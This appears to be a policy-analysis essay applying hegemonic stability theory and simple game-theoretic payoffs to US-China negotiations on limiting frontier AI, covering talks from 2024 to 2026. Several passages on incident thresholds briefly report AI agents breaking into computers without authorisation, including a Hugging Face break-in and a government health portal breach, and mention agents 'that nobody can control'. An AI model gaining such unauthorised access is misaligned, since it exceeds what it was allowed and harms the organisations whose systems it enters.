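| Candidate | Capacity | Interest in limits | Decision to lead | Means to move others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 15 percent of leading compute; several frontier developers | Mixed: shares the danger but wants to catch up | Yes on access and development; no offer to limit capability | Technology, training and rare earths, none of them tied to safety |
| European Union | Little compute; one well-known developer | Strong, with little industry to lose | Binding law at home; doubtful about new limits abroad | Access to its market, fines |
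| Britain | Expert testers who need foreign companies' consent | Strong | Yes as a broker; no binding frontier law | Hosting, expertise, the G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Middle-power coalition | Less than a tenth of leading compute; essential suppliers | Strong, but some members want frontier AI of their own | Joint statements only | Combined markets; chipmaking equipment that would be costly to withhold |
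| United Nations | Scientists, no compute | Members disagree | Guterres is in favour; the United States is opposed | Evidence and legitimacy |

No other state or coalition meets all four conditions for starting a regime that limits AI capability. China comes closest to meeting the capacity condition, but limits on Chinese developers alone would not cover most frontier AI development, so China could start such a regime only with the United States. Its position resembles that of the European Community in 1985, a major CFC producer whose consent was essential. The Community's plan, a cap on new factories, would have cost its industry very little.

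The EU and the other middle powers could set up a more modest regime. They could jointly require independent tests and incident reports from any company that wanted to sell to their customers, and American developers would probably comply. The EU's role would be similar to that of the countries that banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s, but with a much bigger market and almost no production of its own. The other middle powers would be like the Toronto Group without the United States, able to draft proposals and keep the subject under discussion but not to secure limits.

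Britain and the United Nations could only shape an AI regime. Burnham wants to broker AI talks much as Mostafa Tolba brokered the ozone talks, and the G20 presidency gives him a chance to do so. The UN's scientific panel is more like the meetings at which UNEP had experts compare control plans.

An agreement on testing among the EU and its partners would have about as much force as the Vienna Convention. The Convention had enough for the Americans and Europeans to add the Montreal Protocol to it once both were ready to accept limits.

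## What the theory predicts for AI with two leading powers

According to the UN panel's figures, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers. A limit on frontier development would cover most of it if both countries accepted, but would miss a large part if either refused. Hegemonic stability theory was originally about a single dominant state, and different versions of it make different predictions for two leading powers.

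### What each version expects

The strong version of the theory predicts that no regime will form unless one state is both able and willing to lead. If the two countries count as near equals in AI, no state dominates. If the American lead in compute is large enough to make the United States a hegemon, it is unwilling to lead. The strong version therefore predicts no binding limits on AI in either case, and their absence so far is only weak evidence for it.

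Joseph Nye described a related danger in *The Kindleberger Trap*, an essay from January 2017, just before Trump first took office. Nye thought China might repeat the American failure to lead in the 1930s and do too little to maintain an order from which it benefited, even though many people feared that a rising China would be too strong. On AI, the trap would be that the American government stops writing international rules while the Chinese government waits for somebody else to take on the burden. Safety could then suffer even if neither government opposed it.

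Snidal's version allows for a better outcome. In his 1985 abstract, he called hegemonic stability "only a special case of international cooperation", and two states that gain enough from a public good can supply it together as a k-group. Applied to AI, his reasoning oddly implies that a smaller American lead could make limits more likely. While American companies are well ahead, China can leave the precautions at the frontier to them and concentrate on catching up. Once both countries have systems that might escape control, each country's safety depends on the other's precautions as well as its own.

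Writers on dual hegemony think that two rivals can supply public goods side by side. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025), an article in *International Politics*, argues that the United States and China are doing so "for now". China concentrates on goods related to trade and the United States on international security, and together they give other states reasons to keep barriers to trade and investment low. One could describe AI similarly, since American companies do much of the testing of dangerous models while China offers poorer countries open-source software and training.

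Dual hegemony works best for goods that each country can supply separately. If the American navy patrols a sea lane and a Chinese bank pays for a port, a shipping company benefits from both, and neither government has to trust the other. Restraint in AI is much harder to supply this way, because the danger may depend on the least careful developer. Dual hegemony is therefore a reason to expect useful research and technical help from both countries, but not limits on AI development.

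*Artificial Intelligence and International Relations Theories* (2023), by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala, applies hegemonic stability theory, among other theories, to AI. AI is an awkward subject for this theory because it is both the thing to be governed and a source of the power that a state would use to govern it. Making refrigerants did not turn any country into a great military power. A state that limits its own AI may be giving up some of its ability to lead, and it will want to know what its rival is giving up in return.

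### When two rivals can hold back

Suppose each country can either restrain frontier development or race, and the following invented numbers describe the results. If both restrain, each gains 50 in safety and gives up 30 in products and power, a net gain of 20. If both race, each gets 0. A country that restrains alone gives up 30 and is no safer, because its rival's systems are as dangerous as before. The country that races alone gains G, the value of pulling ahead minus the danger from its own systems. In the table, the American result comes first.

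| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 20, 20 | −30, G |
| United States races | G, −30 | 0, 0 |

Let G be a government's payoff from racing while its rival shows restraint. Each government gets 20 if both show restraint, so mutual restraint can hold only if G is below 20. If G is 10, for example, a government that expects restraint from its rival does better by showing restraint too. If G is 40, it does better by racing, and because its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 0.

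Even then it may fail, because a government that expects its rival to race should also race, and get 0 instead of losing 30. Two governments that would both prefer restraint could go on racing out of distrust. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is the better choice when

p × 20 − (1 − p) × 30 > p × G

With a G of 10, a government should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. With a G of 0, the threshold is still 60 percent. A hegemon could solve this problem by restraining itself first and accepting the losses, or by punishing anyone who raced. Without a hegemon, each government needs some other reason to trust its rival.

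Inspections and penalties help by making it less profitable to race alone. Suppose that G is 40, and that inspectors have a chance d of finding a secret training run early enough for the other country to resume racing. The cheater then gets 0, and also pays a penalty P, such as lost trade. Its expected gain from cheating is

(1 − d) × G − d × P

The expected payoff from cheating falls below 20 once inspectors would catch more than half of all cheating, or more than a third if there is a penalty of 20. Early detection also spares the country that kept its word from bearing the full loss of 30.

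A much larger G is harder to offset. If racing alone would bring 400, because the winner expects a decisive and lasting advantage, inspectors would have to catch more than 95 percent of cheating if there were no penalty for it, and just over 90 percent if there were one.

Repetition can partly replace inspection. If the countries face the same choice every year, a cheater gains G once and then loses the 20 a year it would have had from continued restraint. A government that values each year's gain at 80 percent of the previous year's would value the whole series of 20s at 100, so it would turn down a single gain of 40, or even 90.

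That reasoning fails if a single race decides the outcome. On 20 November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). An official who takes this literally must think that G is enormous and that there will be no later rounds in which to punish a cheater.

Other officials describe a more limited aim. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, and was not trying to strangle China. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes him on the relationship as a whole, so his view of AI may differ. But if Washington wanted only a comfortable lead, G would be smaller, and Washington might be satisfied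 with an agreement that preserved its lead.

American chip controls lower China's G, because a Chinese developer short of compute has less to gain from a secret training run. But they could raise the American G, because China would take longer to catch up if the United States broke the agreement.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, with no hegemon above them, froze the number of their launchers for long-range nuclear missiles and restricted their defences against such missiles. Each could count the other's silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. This is good evidence that a k-group of two can restrain itself even over military power. The evidence is somewhat weaker for AI, because satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what model is training inside it.

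### The talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Радио Китай* (2024), the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of a Chinese radio report, says they exchanged views on technological risks and global governance. China also complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

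Trade negotiators were in charge when talks resumed in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. This arrangement has some promise because officials who already negotiate over tariffs and chips could include AI safety in a deal. But it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and Ng reports that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

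The two governments announced the results after Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. Both texts set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House used the term SI where China used AI, and it promised another exchange by November where China promised one in November. Neither text commits a government to limit a model, test one or report any particular incident.

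Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement did not explain what would count as an incident. By mid-November, the governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

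Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's overseas broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Australia says an OpenAI agent also breached one of its government health data portals, and a channel limited to harm in the United States and China might miss such a case.

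Triolo also noted that neither government can pass on a warning it has not received. Both would first need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents. No American federal law requires this yet, so an agreement merely to share information could lead to new duties for American companies, much as Reagan's treaty led to new rules for CFC producers.

Bessent was more specific in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted both countries to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", but said they should have no illusions about their differences.

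Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent had also suggested the talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The second looks like a good subject for two rivals. Neither government gains an advantage over the other if a terrorist group learns to make a pathogen, so G is too small to tempt them much. The main difficulty is that some measures against this spread, such as keeping the most capable models' weights secret, would also restrict Chinese companies that publish theirs.

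### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip rules again. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The most striking result was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent announced the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and named no limits on military systems, while the American side has not explained how much human involvement is enough.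 An officer might have to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

Bessent's words could support either a strict or a loose version of the understanding. As AsiaOne quotes him, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and it should not act alone in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. A strict version would affect competition considerably, although Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. Requiring a person to approve each step would give up some of that speed.

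If the understanding between Trump and Xi is real, it is a little broader than the promise about nuclear weapons that Biden obtained in 2024. But it would restrict how armies use AI, not what AI companies build. It also includes no way to check compliance, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

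Trump went further than Bessent. By Frudd's account, he said the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails", which he has not specified, and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation", so he seems to find rules agreed with Xi more acceptable than rules from an international body. That preference fits a k-group of two better than a large regime, and it also suits a president who likes to make deals in person.

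### The round due in November

The dialogue's next meeting was due before the end of November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. As late as 24 November, Abiri (2026) was still arguing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

No report of the meeting seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately or postponed it. The lack of a report is slightly suspicious, because China's commerce ministry announced the first meeting of a new US-China trade board within a week of its being held by video on 13 November. On 1 December the same ministry accused the United States of using its rules on overseas computing to suppress Chinese AI, United Daily News reported. It is unclear whether that dispute affected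 the dialogue.

The agenda was fairly ambitious, at least as Chinese sources described it. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects. The two sides would agree on a definition of a major risk. They would decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. They would also bring more countries into the discussion. A penalty for concealing an incident would be closer to a binding obligation than anything else in these talks, but it would not limit what either country could build.

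### Warnings are easier than limits

A government that warns its rival about a runaway agent may be embarrassed or reveal a weakness in its systems, but it keeps its lead. Suppose a warning does 1 unit of harm to the sender and prevents 5 units of harm to the other country. If each government sends as many warnings as it receives, each gains 4 units per exchange. A government that kept quiet would avoid 1 unit of harm but risk losing later warnings. Neither government needs a hegemon to make this exchange. Keohane's argument about the demand for regimes explains it well enough, since both governments want to know what to expect.

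The American and Chinese armed forces already have arrangements of this kind. The Korea Times reports that one working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters between the two militaries. Such meetings can prevent accidents without either side giving up any ships, but work on a written memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. The AI dialogue may run into similar trouble if it tries to turn general promises into detailed rules.

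Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he pointed out that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up. In the two-power example, that belief makes G large for both countries, because China might take the lead by racing alone and the United States fears being overtaken. This is a serious difficulty for the hopeful reading of Snidal, since a narrower gap gives both countries more reason to want safety but may also give them more reason to race.

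Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had nearly led to war. That August they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but they took nine more years to limit their missiles. The test ban was relatively easy to check because explosions in the air leave fallout that other countries can detect, and the treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to verify. AI negotiators could likewise begin with something they know how to inspect, such as the number of chips in a large data centre, and leave harder matters until later.

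### Evidence against each version

An incident channel is compatible with every version of the theory. Evidence about limits would distinguish between them better.

| Version | Prediction for AI | What would count against it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One willing leader | No binding limits while no willing state dominates | The United States and China adopt limits that neither imposed or paid for alone | No limits |
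| Kindleberger trap | The United States withdraws and China free-rides | China restrains its own frontier developers first, or bears much of the cost of common rules | China offers training and an organisation, but no limits on capability |
| k-group of two | Limits if cheating pays little and trust is high enough | No limits even though both governments judge the danger serious and have workable inspections | Dialogue and incident channel |
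| Dual hegemony | Each supplies different goods | Either withdraws its goods or uses them mainly to hurt the other | Some goods from both, alongside export controls |

The Kindleberger trap only partly fits the record. China has founded an organisation and promised to pay for training, so it has not been a pure free rider. The United States has withdrawn, and its diplomats have also worked to stop others from creating institutions. But both countries have left it to others to set limits on AI capability, a neglect that Nye's argument would predict.

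Dual hegemony fits AI less well than trade. The article's two hegemons supply goods that keep markets open, while in AI the United States restricts chips and China has used its minerals as leverage. The theory would barely apply to AI if China stopped publishing open models or the United States stopped sharing safety research.

The k-group version is the hardest to refute, because its supporters can explain any failure by saying that G must have been too high. To avoid this, they would have to estimate G before the outcome is known. Officials' statements about the value of winning are some evidence, and their spending on inspection is better evidence. If both governments paid for serious work on monitoring large training runs, distrust would look like the main obstacle. If they refused even to study it, that would probably mean they value the lead more than safety.

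A future agreement could also be consistent with the strong version. The United States might offer chips or threaten Chinese trade until China accepted limits, which would look like coercive hegemony with a single leader. If each country accepted similar burdens and could inspect the other, Snidal's account would fit better. The negotiating record would be better evidence of which had happened than the final text, as it was for ozone.

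The incident channel could provide earlier evidence about trust, if not about limits. Before the two governments agree on a threshold, one country's AI agent might break into a computer in the other. If the responsible government gave warning before the other found out, that would be a good reason to raise an estimate of p. If it kept quiet, its promises about training runs would be less credible, because training runs are easier to hide than break-ins.
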